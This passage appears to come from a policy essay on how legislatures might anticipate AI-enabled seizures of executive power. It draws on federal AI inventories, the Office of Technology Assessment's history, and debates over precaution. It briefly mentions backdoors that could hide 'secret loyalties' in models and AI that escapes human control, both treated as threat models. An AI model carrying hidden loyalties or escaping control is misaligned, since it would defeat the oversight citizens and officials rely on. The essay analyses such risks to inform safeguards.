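| Before deployment | 1,479 | 41% |
| Pilot | 440 | 12% |
| Deployed | 1,040 | 29% |
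| Retired | 314 | 9% |
| None of these | 338 | 9% |

The deployed uses, the pilot uses and the last row add up to exactly 1,818, so the official figure seems to count entries with no clear stage as active.

Most of these uses would probably be easy to withdraw now. Many have not started, agencies have already retired some, and 102 run on versions of Microsoft's Copilot, for which other companies sell substitutes. Another 25 mention Anthropic's Claude, which the Trump administration ordered agencies to stop using after the company's dispute with the Pentagon. That order is evidence that a president can withdraw AI from agencies, but it doesn't show whether anyone else can.

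Dependence on contractors is greater among systems already in operation. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) finds that contractors worked on 72% of the deployed uses for which agencies disclose who did the work. It also counts only 160 federal job listings since the start of 2025 for full-time roles that explicitly require AI expertise. An agency that wanted to drop a contractor might therefore have nobody able to build a replacement system. Some conservatives worry that AI will entrench the bureaucracy and frustrate the president too, as the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* (2026) argues.

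Some AI tools would be hard to ban even though the government could easily stop using them. The Administration for Children and Families, which funds welfare and childcare programmes, has AI tools for finding grants and job descriptions that conflict with Trump's orders against diversity programmes. Officials could switch these tools off tomorrow and read the documents themselves. But the tools serve the president's policy, so Congress would probably need enough votes to override a veto to ban them.

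OMB does impose safeguards on "high-impact" uses, those in which AI is the principal basis for a decision with serious effects on people. Agencies had to bring them into line with minimum standards by April 2026 or stop using them. FedScoop found that some agencies instead removed the high-impact label around that time. They may have had good reasons, but it is as if carmakers could choose which of their models the exhaust rules covered. Of the 445 uses that still have the label, AI Analytics finds only 16 for which the agency reports an established way to appeal. (Most agencies left that field blank, so more may exist.)

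The inventory is least informative about the AI uses that would matter most in a seizure of power. It leaves out the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies' national security work, and Brookings notes that it also omits AI deployed through the cost-cutting team DOGE. The fact that a civilian chatbot is easy to withdraw is weak evidence of how hard it would be to withdraw AI from an army.

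### Objections to the dilemma

Genus and Stirling discuss some critics who object that Collingridge treated technology as something outside society, which society then controls. Collingridge replied that social and institutional matters were obviously involved. Liebert and Schmidt find three assumptions in the dilemma, about time, knowledge, and which actors have the power to intervene. The assumption about actors is the weakest for government AI, because Collingridge pictured a government restraining a technology from outside, but a president who runs agencies with AI is one of the people who would need restraining.

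Genus and Stirling also fault Collingridge for not explaining how people excluded from a decision could influence it when others have far more power. His later work held that learning by trial and error needs "disparate interest groups sharing power, each having a veto". A power grab removes those vetoes, so his remedy can help prevent one but would be of little use afterward.

Small steps don't guarantee safety either, so somebody has to track their combined effect. Charles Lindblom, the political scientist whose work most influenced Collingridge's preference for small steps, accepted that they can add up to large changes, as in the earlier example of a government that automates its tax audits, then its benefits appeals, then its police dispatch.

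Demanding that every choice be easy to correct also has drawbacks. Liebert and Schmidt warn that applying Collingridge's criteria strictly could stop the development of new technologies altogether. Even Rozenshtein, who fears AI's effect on presidential power, expects it to make public services faster and less biased. Automating benefits offices one region at a time keeps most of that gain, but requiring every office to always be able to return to paper would lose much of it.

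### When early becomes late

Collingridge never said when early becomes late, and Liebert and Schmidt note that he was not very specific about either word. This makes the dilemma hard to use as advice, because people who want to wait can always say it is still early.

There may be no sharp boundary to find. Suppose that each year legislators become more likely to understand a harm well enough to write a useful rule, but less likely to be able to enforce it. If the two chances are independent, multiplying them gives the chance of a rule that is both useful and enforceable:

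| Year | Chance of understanding the harm | Chance of enforcing a rule | Chance of both | Chance of both if enforcement stays at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.72 |

The numbers are invented, but they show why advice that works for regulating car exhaust may not work for regulating political power. If enforcement stays at 0.9, the chance of a good rule is highest in year 4, though people suffer the harm in the meantime. If the people being regulated are gaining the means to refuse to comply, the best year is year 2, when legislators probably still don't understand the harm.

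AI also has many uses, and they don't all become hard to control at the same time. In his October 2025 lecture, Rozenshtein described five mechanisms by which AI could concentrate power in the presidency. Each has a part that already exists and a part that was still hypothetical when he spoke:

| Mechanism | What already exists | What he imagines |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency powers | More than 40 national emergencies in force at once | An AI-driven attack after which emergency monitoring of networks and payments never ends |
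| Perfect enforcement | Facial recognition databases covering tens of millions of Americans | One system that finds every visa overstay and orders action against each person |
| Information dominance | A Chinese company's system that answers online posts with personalised propaganda | A White House system that floods Americans' feeds during a scandal |
| National security "black box" | Military video analysis that lets 20 people do the work of 2,000 | A cyberattack that AI launches within a second, before any officer knows |
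| Unitary executive, meaning full presidential control of the executive branch | AI that sorts federal employees' emails | A model of the president's views that checks every agency's decisions |

Rozenshtein argues that all five are possible with existing tools or will be within a few years. The evidence is strongest for the unitary executive. In early 2025, DOGE used a Meta model to classify employees' replies to an email offering deferred resignation, and later used AI to judge whether their work was "mission critical". The grant-screening tools at the Administration for Children and Families do a small part of what his imagined model would do. Eric Ueland, an OMB official, has also suggested using AI to keep agencies in line with "presidential intent".

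The case for perfect enforcement as a mechanism is weaker, because even if software finds every visa overstay, officers still have to make the arrests. Emergency powers grew without AI, so the evidence for that mechanism is mostly about how presidents behave in a crisis. The black box mechanism is the hardest to judge from outside, because the systems that would show its extent are secret.

In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, DiNapoli (2026) thinks the larger risk is a single model in the Oval Office that draws on information from the whole government and advises the president directly. Most restrictions on government AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which the president does not have to follow. He calls such a model inevitable, mainly because chief executives and federal agencies increasingly use AI. This trend makes the model likely, but a president who distrusts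 AI could still decline to use it.

Legislators could already write a specific ban on using AI to search employees' messages for signs of disloyalty, because Rozenshtein is probably right that software able to judge whether someone's work matters could also judge their loyalty. A rule for DiNapoli's model would involve more guesswork, since nobody yet knows whether presidents would treat it as one adviser among many or simply do what it recommends.

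## Technology assessment offices and their record

Some legislatures try to reduce this guesswork by paying specialists to study new technologies before members have to vote on them. The US Congress opened the first such office in the 1970s, and several European parliaments followed. If these offices can spot political dangers early and legislators act on the findings, anticipatory adaptation doesn't have to depend on luck.

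A study usually starts when a committee picks a topic and asks what the technology can do, whom it might help or harm, and how the law could respond. The *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* from EPTA, the network of European assessment offices, describes the procedure at TAB, which serves the German Bundestag. TAB's staff read the research and consult experts, paying attention to scientific disagreements and the positions of interest groups. They also advise the committee on which outside specialists to commission for the central questions.

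A technology assessment study typically sets out several options with their advantages and drawbacks but doesn't recommend one. Legislators often prefer this because they want to make up their own minds. This format also lets them adopt the convenient options and ignore the rest.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Before Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, it depended heavily on the executive branch for technical advice. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees judging a research programme often had to rely on the scientists who had thought of it and would spend the money. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* also cites Peter Blair, a historian of the office, who writes that many saw the OTA as part of Congress's effort to reassert its authority against Richard Nixon.

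Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, sat on OTA's board, and the chair alternated between the two chambers. Committee chairs could request studies for themselves or for the senior member of the minority party. From 1985, Congress capped the staff at 143, but OTA also hired many contractors. Its budget peaked at $21.3 million in 1995. In just over two decades, it produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents.

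Critics called OTA slow and biased. A full report could take 18 months or more, and some came out after Congress had decided. The worst dispute over bias concerned the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation accused OTA staff of trying to discredit the plan, although it praised the agency's quality control and thought Congress needed independent analysis. OTA's director asked three analysts to review the disputed study, and they commended it. Heritage replied that the reviewers were unsympathetic to missile defence. Rush Holt, a physicist who later served in Congress, thought OTA had simply seen that the technology wouldn't work as claimed.

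### The 1985 report on surveillance

In 1983, Representative Robert Kastenmeier, who chaired the House subcommittee on civil liberties, asked OTA to study new communications technologies and the privacy protection existing law gave them. The main wiretapping law, from 1968, covered only conversations that a human ear could overhear.

A small team prepared the Office of Technology Assessment's *Federal Government Information Technology* (1985) with advice from a 20-member panel. The team held a workshop with FBI officials and civil liberties lawyers, and sent federal agencies a questionnaire that 142 parts of the government answered. Of these, 35 used or planned to use electronic surveillance. Respondents also reported 85 computerised record systems for law enforcement, investigation or intelligence, which held about 288 million records on 114 million people, some of whom may appear in several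 systems. None of the operators provided figures on the records' accuracy.

The team identified five stages at which someone could intercept an email, from the sender's computer to the copies kept by the email company, and found little or no legal protection at most of them. They also warned that the government could link its databases into the equivalent of a national surveillance system. For example, it could check a list of suspects against food stamp and social security records, and later against travel and credit card transactions.

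Kastenmeier released the report at a hearing on October 24, 1985. Fred Weingarten, who managed OTA's communications programme, testified that surveillance had always required a lot of labour, which discouraged governments from using it on a large scale. He said software that understood speech and images could essentially automate it. This is close to the modern worry about AI-enabled power grabs. At the time, no agency in OTA's survey used AI for surveillance, and only three planned to.

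The study was unclassified, so the team left out the NSA, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency. This left a large gap, because the NSA was behind some of the most serious secret surveillance, including SHAMROCK and, after the study, George W. Bush's warrantless programme. The team also treated surveillance mainly as a matter of balancing civil liberties against legitimate investigation. They recognised that it could discourage lawful political activity, but paid little attention to incumbents who might use it to stay in power, even though Nixon had resigned only eleven years earlier.

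### What Congress did with the report

A year after the hearing, Congress passed the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986. OTA probably strengthened the case for the bill, but others had started it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986* (1986) traces the law to a 1984 letter in which Senator Patrick Leahy asked the attorney general whether the wiretap law covered email. Leahy, Kastenmeier and their co-sponsors introduced their bills five weeks before OTA's report came out. However, the committee quoted OTA on how weak the protection for email was, and Kastenmeier may have learned of the findings early.

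Comparing OTA's options with what Congress did gives a better idea of which ones legislators wanted:

| OTA's option | What Congress did |
|---|---|
| Protect all phone calls alike | Covered mobile phones in 1986 and cordless phones in 1994 |
| Protect data sent between computers | Did so in 1986 |
| Protect email at every stage, like a sealed letter | Did so only in part, with weaker rules for older stored messages |
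| Bring video surveillance under the wiretap law | Didn't pass Kastenmeier's separate bill |
| Create a board to oversee government databases | Created no such board, but regulated the matching of records between agencies in 1988 |

Congress acted mainly where businesses and the police also stood to gain. CTIA (1985), the mobile phone industry's trade association, testified that privacy protection would help its business grow. AT&T, IBM and the American Civil Liberties Union supported the law. So did the Justice Department, partly because it expanded the list of crimes for which investigators could get a wiretap order. A database board would have given companies and the police no comparable benefit, and it would have restricted the government itself.

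OTA's warning about linked databases became more relevant in March 2025, when Donald Trump ordered agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified records. The order presented this as a way to find waste and fraud. Linked records can do that, but they would also help an administration that wanted to find its opponents.

Even the part of OTA's advice that Congress followed became outdated. The 1986 law let the government get emails stored for more than 180 days with a subpoena, which is easier to obtain than a warrant. McCutcheon (2024) describes a decade of failed attempts to reform the rules on stored messages. The Congressional Research Service's *Stored Communications Act* covers 2015 bills that would have required a warrant regardless of the email's age, and notes that agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission relied on subpoenas. The old rules were still on the books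 in March 2026, and *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* (Pell and Salgado, 2026) called them "the mullet of surveillance law". However, a 2010 appeals court ruling had already fixed much of the problem by leading large email companies to insist on warrants.

### The offices that survive

Germany began debating technology assessment in 1972–73, prompted by the creation of OTA, but EPTA records that the Bundestag didn't vote to set up its own office until 1989. Britain's POST and the European Parliament's STOA also date from the late 1980s. In the United States, GAO took over some of OTA's work.

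| Office | Who oversees it | Who does the work | Main product |
|---|---|---|---|
| POST, UK Parliament | A board of MPs, peers and outside experts | Its own staff and visiting researchers | Short briefings |
| TAB, German Bundestag | The committee responsible for research | A research institute in Karlsruhe | Long studies |
| STOA, European Parliament | A panel of members | Parliamentary staff and contractors | Studies with policy options |
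| GAO's technology team, US Congress | The head of GAO | GAO analysts | Assessments with policy options |

POST's briefings suit members who have little time. Its staff consult widely with experts and interested groups to write them (w4mp, *POST*, 2025). A long study can go deeper, but OTA's experience suggests that it may arrive too late. TAB has also worked quickly, delivering a study of ChatGPT within months of the chatbot's release. GAO produced only 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, but in 2019 it set up a larger team and planned to expand it from 49 analysts to 140.

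The STOA study that came closest to examining a threat to political freedom was a 1998 report on "technologies of political control" by Steve Wright of the Omega Foundation, a British research group. Wright wrote that the NSA routinely intercepted phone calls, faxes and emails across Europe. The claim caused an uproar, and in 2000 the European Parliament set up a special committee to investigate. In September 2001 the Parliament concluded that an American-led interception system existed, and it urged people to encrypt their emails. But the Parliament had no authority over the NSA and very little over European intelligence services. The September 11 attacks came six days after the vote, and governments on both sides of the Atlantic soon expanded surveillance.

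In both Washington and Strasbourg, researchers noticed a political danger before most legislators did. It was harder to get a legislature to restrict the government, or to find one with the authority to do so. Two good warnings are too few to establish how often such offices are right. That would require going through all of OTA's 750 documents and counting the misses too.

### Measuring influence on law

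Nobody has a good measure of how much these offices change the law. EPTA says that German bills never cite the sources that inspired them, and that TAB is only one of many sources. Evaluators therefore use indirect evidence, especially whether members are satisfied with the studies. This is a weak test, because a member can like a study and still vote as they would have without it. EPTA says even satisfaction is difficult to measure in Britain, because parliamentarians are hard to survey or interview. In *The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology*, Bennett sees POST's impact especially in committee scrutiny. A better question from a committee might change a minister's policy without the change appearing in a bill.

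Tracing one law in detail, as with the 1986 Act, gives stronger evidence. It can show that OTA's report didn't prompt the bill, but not what Congress would have passed without OTA. Comparing many laws wouldn't easily show this either, because committees tend to request studies on subjects where they already want to legislate, as Kastenmeier did. Laws would therefore often follow studies even if the studies had no effect.

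### What today's AI institutes study

Governments have set up new bodies to study AI, but these mainly study hazards other than power grabs. Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, concentrates on dangers such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and AI that escapes human control. Its work on persuasion is the most closely related to political power. In 2025 its researchers and their colleagues published an experiment that tested what makes AI persuasive by having nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with chatbots.

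The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, received its name and remit in June 2025. The department told it to focus on "demonstrable" risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. A laboratory can test whether a model helps someone hack a power station, but it can't easily test whether a president would use the same model to seize power, because that depends on who controls the model and who could refuse to help. The centre looks for backdoors, which could hide the secret loyalties Forethought fears, but its remit mentions them only in foreign adversaries' AI systems.

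The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, covers a wider range of topics. Its first edition, in January 2025, discussed the concentration of the AI market in a few companies. The main risk it described there was that many industries might come to depend on the same few systems, which could all fail at once.

All this work could help prevent a power grab, because a usurper might use hacking, persuasion or hidden loyalties. But somebody also has to study which officials could command these systems and who could stop them. A Commerce Department office is badly placed to do that, since it answers to the president. OTA answered to Congress, so it could at least send questionnaires to the president's agencies and publish their answers.

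### Offices that politicians can close

An office that studies abuses of power will eventually annoy the people who fund it. The closure of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) is the obvious example, though the reasons for it were mixed. In the 1994 elections, Republicans won both houses of Congress for the first time in forty years, after promising to shrink the government. Ron Packard, who led the House subcommittee responsible for OTA's budget, said the office had done a good job but duplicated the work of other agencies. Congress rejected a plan to keep about two-thirds of the budget and move the work to the Congressional Research Service. OTA's *The OTA Legacy* records that the office closed on September 29, 1995.

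When OTA closed, the missile defence dispute was about a decade old, and the office had survived several years of it under a Republican Senate. Unwelcome findings therefore don't fully explain the closure, but they probably lost OTA the Republican support it needed when Congress was looking for something to cut. A 2004 article in *The New Atlantis* argued that Republicans opposed bringing OTA back mainly because they believed it was biased.

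Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), so it could reopen the office by funding it. In 2019 the House approved $6 million for OTA, but the final budget left the money out. The Ash Center's *Science, Technology, and Democracy* (2024) proposes a successor called the Technology Assessment Service. As of December 2026, Congress had funded neither. In 2025 House Republicans proposed cutting the Government Accountability Office's (GAO) budget by about half while GAO was investigating dozens of cases in which the administration might have illegally withheld money. The final budget kept GAO's funding roughly level.

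Germany's arrangement makes it harder to close its technology assessment office suddenly. According to the Bundestag's *Büro für Technikfolgen-Abschätzung* (TAB), an outside research institute runs the office under a fixed-term contract, which the responsible committee voted unanimously in June 2023 to extend until 2028. The Bundestag could still let the contract lapse, but the institute would keep its other work and many of its experts. Sharing the work of assessment among countries also helps it continue. The United States declined to back the second International AI Safety Report in February 2026, and Bengio's team published it anyway.

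An office's reports also remain publicly available after it closes. OTA's 1985 report, for example, includes advice on where to put a board that would oversee government databases. OTA thought a board reporting to the president could easily become politicised, and that one reporting to Congress would be more independent but might lose touch with how agencies work.

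## Precaution and the objections to regulating speculative harms

Legislators who receive a warning like OTA's still have to decide how much evidence they need before acting. The best-known answer is the *precautionary principle*, a family of rules under which uncertainty about a serious harm does not justify inaction. Governments mostly apply it to pollution, chemicals and food, but people argued about constitutions in similar terms two centuries earlier.

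### Weak, strong and catastrophe-only versions

The standard weak version of the precautionary principle comes from the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration. Under it, a lack of full scientific certainty about "threats of serious or irreversible damage" to the environment is not a reason for "postponing cost-effective measures". Suppose a legislator applied the same idea to a rule requiring police AI systems to log their orders. The legislator couldn't reject the rule just because nobody had proved that a mayor would misuse the systems, but could still reject it for costing too much.

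In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) considers weak versions of the principle a truism, though a useful one when companies demand certainty before anyone regulates them. He suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence might justify only more research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify public disclosure, and stronger evidence still might justify legal controls.

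The Wingspread Statement goes much further than Rio because it isn't limited to serious damage or cost-effective measures. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met to write it in 1998, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. It calls for precautions against any threat to health or the environment, "even if some cause-and-effect relationships are not fully established scientifically", and places the burden of proof on the people proposing an activity "rather than the public". Under a rule like this, a police department would have to show that its AI dispatch system was safe from misuse before switching it on. No department could comply if that meant proving that no future mayor could ever misuse the system.

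Some versions of the precautionary principle apply only when the worst outcome would be catastrophic or irreversible, and in those cases they require more than the Rio Declaration does. They would cover the permanent seizure of a state, but not a mayor's rigging of one election.

### Why the strong version can forbid everything

Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle gives no guidance. Almost every choice carries some risk, so a rule against risky steps forbids regulating, not regulating and everything in between. For example, strict testing keeps dangerous medicines off the market, but some patients may die waiting for the good ones.

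Safeguards against power grabs have the same problem. 80,000 Hours points out that closer government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. Publicising the danger could also give ambitious people the idea of seizing power, or lead them to do it first because they fear a rival will. Taken literally, the Wingspread wording would rule out both passing an oversight law and leaving the companies alone.

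Sunstein thinks the strong version of the precautionary principle seems useful only because people notice some risks and overlook others. Vivid dangers come to mind easily, and people often ignore how unlikely they are. Someone who has just pictured drones over the Capitol may not consider what effects a law against them would have.

Noah Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends the principle partly because it makes companies research the risks of what they sell. This argument applies well to military AI, since the company that trained a system knows far more about it than any legislator. But requiring research only helps with questions that research can answer, such as whether the system accepts orders from outside the chain of command, and not with how a future president will use it.

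The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), answers Sunstein by limiting the principle to cases where *maximin* is reasonable. Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Drawing on John Rawls, Gardiner requires four conditions:

- Decision-makers have no reliable probabilities.
- They care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees.
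- The other options have outcomes they could not accept.
- The outcomes they are considering are realistic.

Suppose a city can let one commander control all its police drones, require two commanders to agree on any large deployment, or do without drones. If a seizure by drone is realistic and nobody can estimate its probability, Gardiner's conditions count against the single commander, because a second signature costs the city very little. They don't support giving up drones altogether if the drones also find missing children, since people care a lot about that gain. So his conditions favour narrow safeguards over broad bans. (*There is no core to precaution*, a 2009 reply that uses examples from navigation, argues that several separate practices match people's intuitions about precaution better than Gardiner's single rule.)

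Maximin is also a poor guide when avoiding the worst case is itself dangerous. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, which names AI as a possible application, argues that eliminating the worst case may impose high costs and risks, give up very large benefits, or create new risks that are just as uncertain.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (Buchak, 2023) distinguishes two reasons people might reason from the worst case, ambiguity aversion and risk avoidance. Ambiguity-averse people assume unfavourable odds when they can't assign precise probabilities, while risk-avoidant people give extra weight to bad outcomes even when they know the odds. If forecasters showed that power grabs were very unlikely, ambiguity-averse people could stop assuming the worst, but risk-avoidant people might still want safeguards.

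Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), answers the paralysis objection with a requirement of proportionality. *Consistency* means that people can't use a version of the principle to recommend a precaution that the same version would give them reason to forbid. *Efficiency* means that they should choose the least costly of the precautions that pass this test. Suppose legislators act against any plausible route to a lasting loss of democratic control. They couldn't then give the president emergency power to take over AI companies, because that power is itself a plausible route to such a loss. Sending copies of government AI logs to a court would probably pass. Consistency therefore removes much of the paralysis, but legislators still have to judge which routes are plausible, and they often disagree about that.

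Sunstein himself supports precaution against the worst harms. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he argues that when a harm is irreversible and regulators know little about its size or likelihood, they should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. An agency that automates its police dispatch but keeps its trained dispatchers for five years is paying for such an option. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), he adds that people sometimes underrate the expected value of avoiding catastrophic losses, and that politicians put off precautions whose benefits come much later than their costs. Both points apply to power grabs, though some of the politicians deciding might also benefit from the delay.

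### Vermeule's case against worst-case constitutions

Adrian Vermeule's *The Constitution of Risk* (2014) applies this debate to constitutions. Vermeule, a law professor at Harvard, sees constitutional rules as ways to manage political risks such as coups, and opposes designing them systematically around the worst case.

In a chapter called *Precautionary Constitutionalism*, he begins with the best case for the view he rejects. He writes that after a coup, institutions "may be swept away or else left in place as a sham". He finds this worry in Plutarch's life of Publicola, a Roman consul after the overthrow of the kings. Publicola's law let anyone kill a would-be tyrant without trial, provided the killer could then prove the victim's guilt. Plutarch explained that such a man might go unnoticed until he was too powerful to put on trial. Forethought's argument for acting first is very similar,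 although few people today would support a law like Publicola's.

In the next chapter, *Optimizing Constitutionalism*, Vermeule sets out four kinds of objection, many of them from the American founders.

*Futility* means that a precaution won't restrain anyone when it matters. Alexander Hamilton argued that a ban on peacetime armies would fail because governments would ignore it or stretch its exceptions whenever they felt threatened.

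*Jeopardy* means that a precaution endangers other goods. For example, a country that goes without an army to prevent a military takeover might lose its property to a foreign invader. Vermeule concludes that the best level of political abuse is above zero, because preventing all of it would sacrifice too many other goods.

*Perversity* means that a precaution causes the abuse it is meant to prevent. If checks and balances block every reform, voters in a crisis may welcome a dictator who can remove those checks. Vermeule also cites research suggesting a roughly one-in-eight chance that term limits increase the risk of an executive coup. A president who can't run again has less reason to follow the rules. In a sceptical review, the law professor Jonathan Turley observes that Vermeule calls the danger from limits on presidents "remote" but keeps returning to it. Vermeule answers the fear of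 dictatorship by pointing to another low-probability catastrophe, which can show that there are risks both in limiting presidents and in not limiting them, but not that these risks are equal.

The last objection is that precaution is unnecessary because harms can be remedied afterwards. When the Supreme Court considered in 1928 whether states could tax sales to the federal government, the majority relied on an old maxim that the power to tax is the power to destroy. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes replied that it was not "while this Court sits", since judges could strike down a destructive tax if a state passed one.

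| Objection | A version about AI | Does it need institutions to survive the abuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Futility | The president ignores a ban on robot soldiers | No |
| Jeopardy | The ban leaves the country open to a foreign attack | Mostly no |
| Perversity | Limits on government AI cause failures that make voters want a strongman | No |
| Remedies afterwards | Courts stop each misuse of robot soldiers as it happens | Yes |

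So a successful seizure would defeat Holmes's argument, because the Court might no longer sit or might have no way to enforce its orders. The claim that some abuse is acceptable is reasonable for a corrupt contract that a later government can cancel, but much less so for an abuse that ends elections. Vermeule acknowledges the extreme case in which abuses ["immunize themselves from correction"](Vermeule). The other objections still apply, because a bad safeguard can be useless or harmful however permanent a dictatorship would be.

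Vermeule wants designers to weigh the risks of a precaution alongside the risks it prevents, an approach the economist Albert Hirschman called the "mature position". His main example is a 2013 appeals court ruling on the president's power to fill posts while the Senate is away. To stop presidents from bypassing the Senate, the court barred such appointments during any break within a session. Vermeule objected that this let a Senate minority keep offices empty, and suggested a minimum break of about ten days instead, based on past practice. In June 2014 the Supreme Court held that a break of less than ten days is presumptively too short. Weighing both risks still produced a limit on the president, which was more workable than the appeals court's ban.

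### Whether fear of dictatorship is irrational

Eric Posner and Vermeule (2009) had earlier argued in *Tyrannophobia* that Americans worry too much about dictators. They write that the United States has never had a dictatorship or even been likely to have one. They think other explanations fit this record better than the idea that fear of dictators prevented dictatorship, and that this fear hinders reforms the country needs.

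Vermeule (2011), in *The Constitution in 2020*, argues that fear of public opinion restrains presidents, while Congress and the courts mostly defer to them. He thinks modern government also helps create a large class of educated, wealthy people with the time and money to oppose abuses. He cites research by Adam Przeworski and colleagues finding that no democracy had become authoritarian once average income passed about $6,000 in 1995 dollars. More recently, Jason Brownlee and Kenny Miao, in *Why Democracies Survive*, found that wealthy democracies remain very likely to last, with a few exceptions such as Turkey.

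This is good evidence about ordinary politics, but AI might remove the reasons wealth protects democracy. Brownlee and Miao count only countries whose wealth comes from industry, excluding those that depend on oil or minerals. 80,000 Hours argues that if AI companies came to provide most of a government's revenue, the government would have less reason to serve citizens whose work it no longer needed. Such a country could be very rich and still resemble an oil state, because its government would depend little on its citizens for revenue.

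In *The Value of "Tyrannophobia"*, the law professor Tom Ginsburg (2022) disagrees with Posner and Vermeule, arguing that worrying about tyranny helps democracies survive because it can help keep political competition alive. If he is right, a low rate of dictatorship is weak evidence that people worry too much, just as a low rate of burglary in a street full of locked doors is weak evidence against locks. But this argument could justify any amount of worry, so it can't show how much is right.

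Calling the fear a phobia can also serve those in power, because it lets people dismiss a warning without checking whether it is true. Verfassungsblog's *Trump Derangement Syndrome or the Foolish Fear of Tyranny* (2026) compares the term with the "syndrome" that some supporters of Donald Trump attribute to his critics, a label that has the same effect.

### Anticipation and resilience

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky asked more generally whether societies become safer by preventing dangers or by getting better at coping with them. He called prevention *anticipation*, in which a central authority predicts and stops dangers before they do damage. *Resilience* is the capacity to deal with unexpected dangers once they appear and to recover from them.

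Wildavsky preferred to anticipate dangers that people can predict well, and to build resilience where uncertainty is large. A city that spends its whole budget on flood walls has nothing left for an earthquake, while money, skilled people and spare hospital beds help in either disaster. He objected to what he called "trial without error", a rule that nobody may try anything new without a guarantee against harm. Such a rule prevents people from discovering both what is dangerous and what makes them safer.

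His examples were hazards such as nuclear accidents and toxic chemicals, which leave a society able to learn from its mistakes. A power grab is a harder case because it attacks the institutions a country would use to recover. Resilience can still help before a seizure is complete, as it did when South Korea's lawmakers voted down martial law.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, apply this approach in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly even when the tools improve fast. They therefore oppose drastic steps such as restricting powerful AI to a few licensed companies. They argue that such a restriction would concentrate power and leave society dependent on those companies getting everything right. They prefer measures that help in many possible futures,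 including incident reporting, whistleblower protection and support for a free press.

"AI as Normal Technology" lists concentration of power, mass surveillance and democratic backsliding among AI's systemic risks, and argues that such risks are more important than a machine takeover if AI is a normal technology. But the essay isn't about coups, and slow adoption is less reassuring when the adopter is a ruler. A hospital adopts AI slowly partly because it must avoid harming patients, whereas a president who wants obedient software might accept many mistakes.

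Their later writing comes closer to Forethought's concerns. In November 2025 they published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with several people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years. Both sides agreed that AI able to do nearly everything people can do would not be a normal technology. They also agreed that a secret, very rapid acceleration of AI inside one company would be bad, and that governments should watch for it. Forethought thinks such an acceleration could give a small group exclusive access to the strongest systems.

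The disagreement about timing is also smaller than the word "resilience" suggests. A whistleblower law that Congress passes before anyone has misused AI to seize power is anticipatory adaptation, even if its supporters call it resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly oppose anticipatory measures that depend on a single forecast being correct.

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, is more opposed to acting early. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), he argued that people should generally be free to try new technologies unless there is a compelling case that they will cause serious harm. He warned that basing policy on worst-case scenarios prevents the best outcomes. For AI, he would rely on existing law, such as product liability, and he told a House subcommittee in May 2025 that Congress should pause new state AI laws.

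Thierer mostly worries about governments seizing power in the name of safety. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), he argued that proposals for worldwide control of AI could require oppressive surveillance and might themselves threaten freedom. This is a serious objection to safeguards that give officials power over AI companies, but it doesn't apply to a rule that stops the president from using AI to screen civil servants for loyalty, because that rule restricts the government rather than inventors. His reliance on liability also has the same weakness as Holmes's argument, since an opposition party can't get redress from a usurper who controls the courts.

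### What makes a harm speculative

Opponents of early safeguards often call power grabs speculative, but the word can mean that a harm has no precedent, that nobody knows its probability, or that nobody has shown how it could happen. Narayanan and Kapoor use a fourth definition, in which a risk is speculative if it might turn out to be zero and further observation could settle the question. Nuclear war isn't speculative by that definition, but a collision with the asteroid 2024 YR4 was. Astronomers briefly put the chance of a collision in 2032 at about 3%, then ruled it out after tracking the asteroid for longer.

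*Clapper v. Amnesty International* is a good test of these definitions. In 2008 human rights groups, lawyers and journalists challenged Section 702, the new law on warrantless surveillance of foreigners abroad. They feared the NSA would intercept their calls and emails with clients and sources. On February 26, 2013, the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that they couldn't sue, because they had not shown that this harm was "certainly impending".

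Justice Samuel Alito's majority opinion said the alleged harm rested on a chain of guesses. The government would have to target the plaintiffs' foreign contacts, use Section 702 to do it, get approval from the FISA court, intercept messages, and catch the plaintiffs' messages among them. Justice Stephen Breyer replied in dissent that the harm was about as likely as most future events that people predict using common sense.

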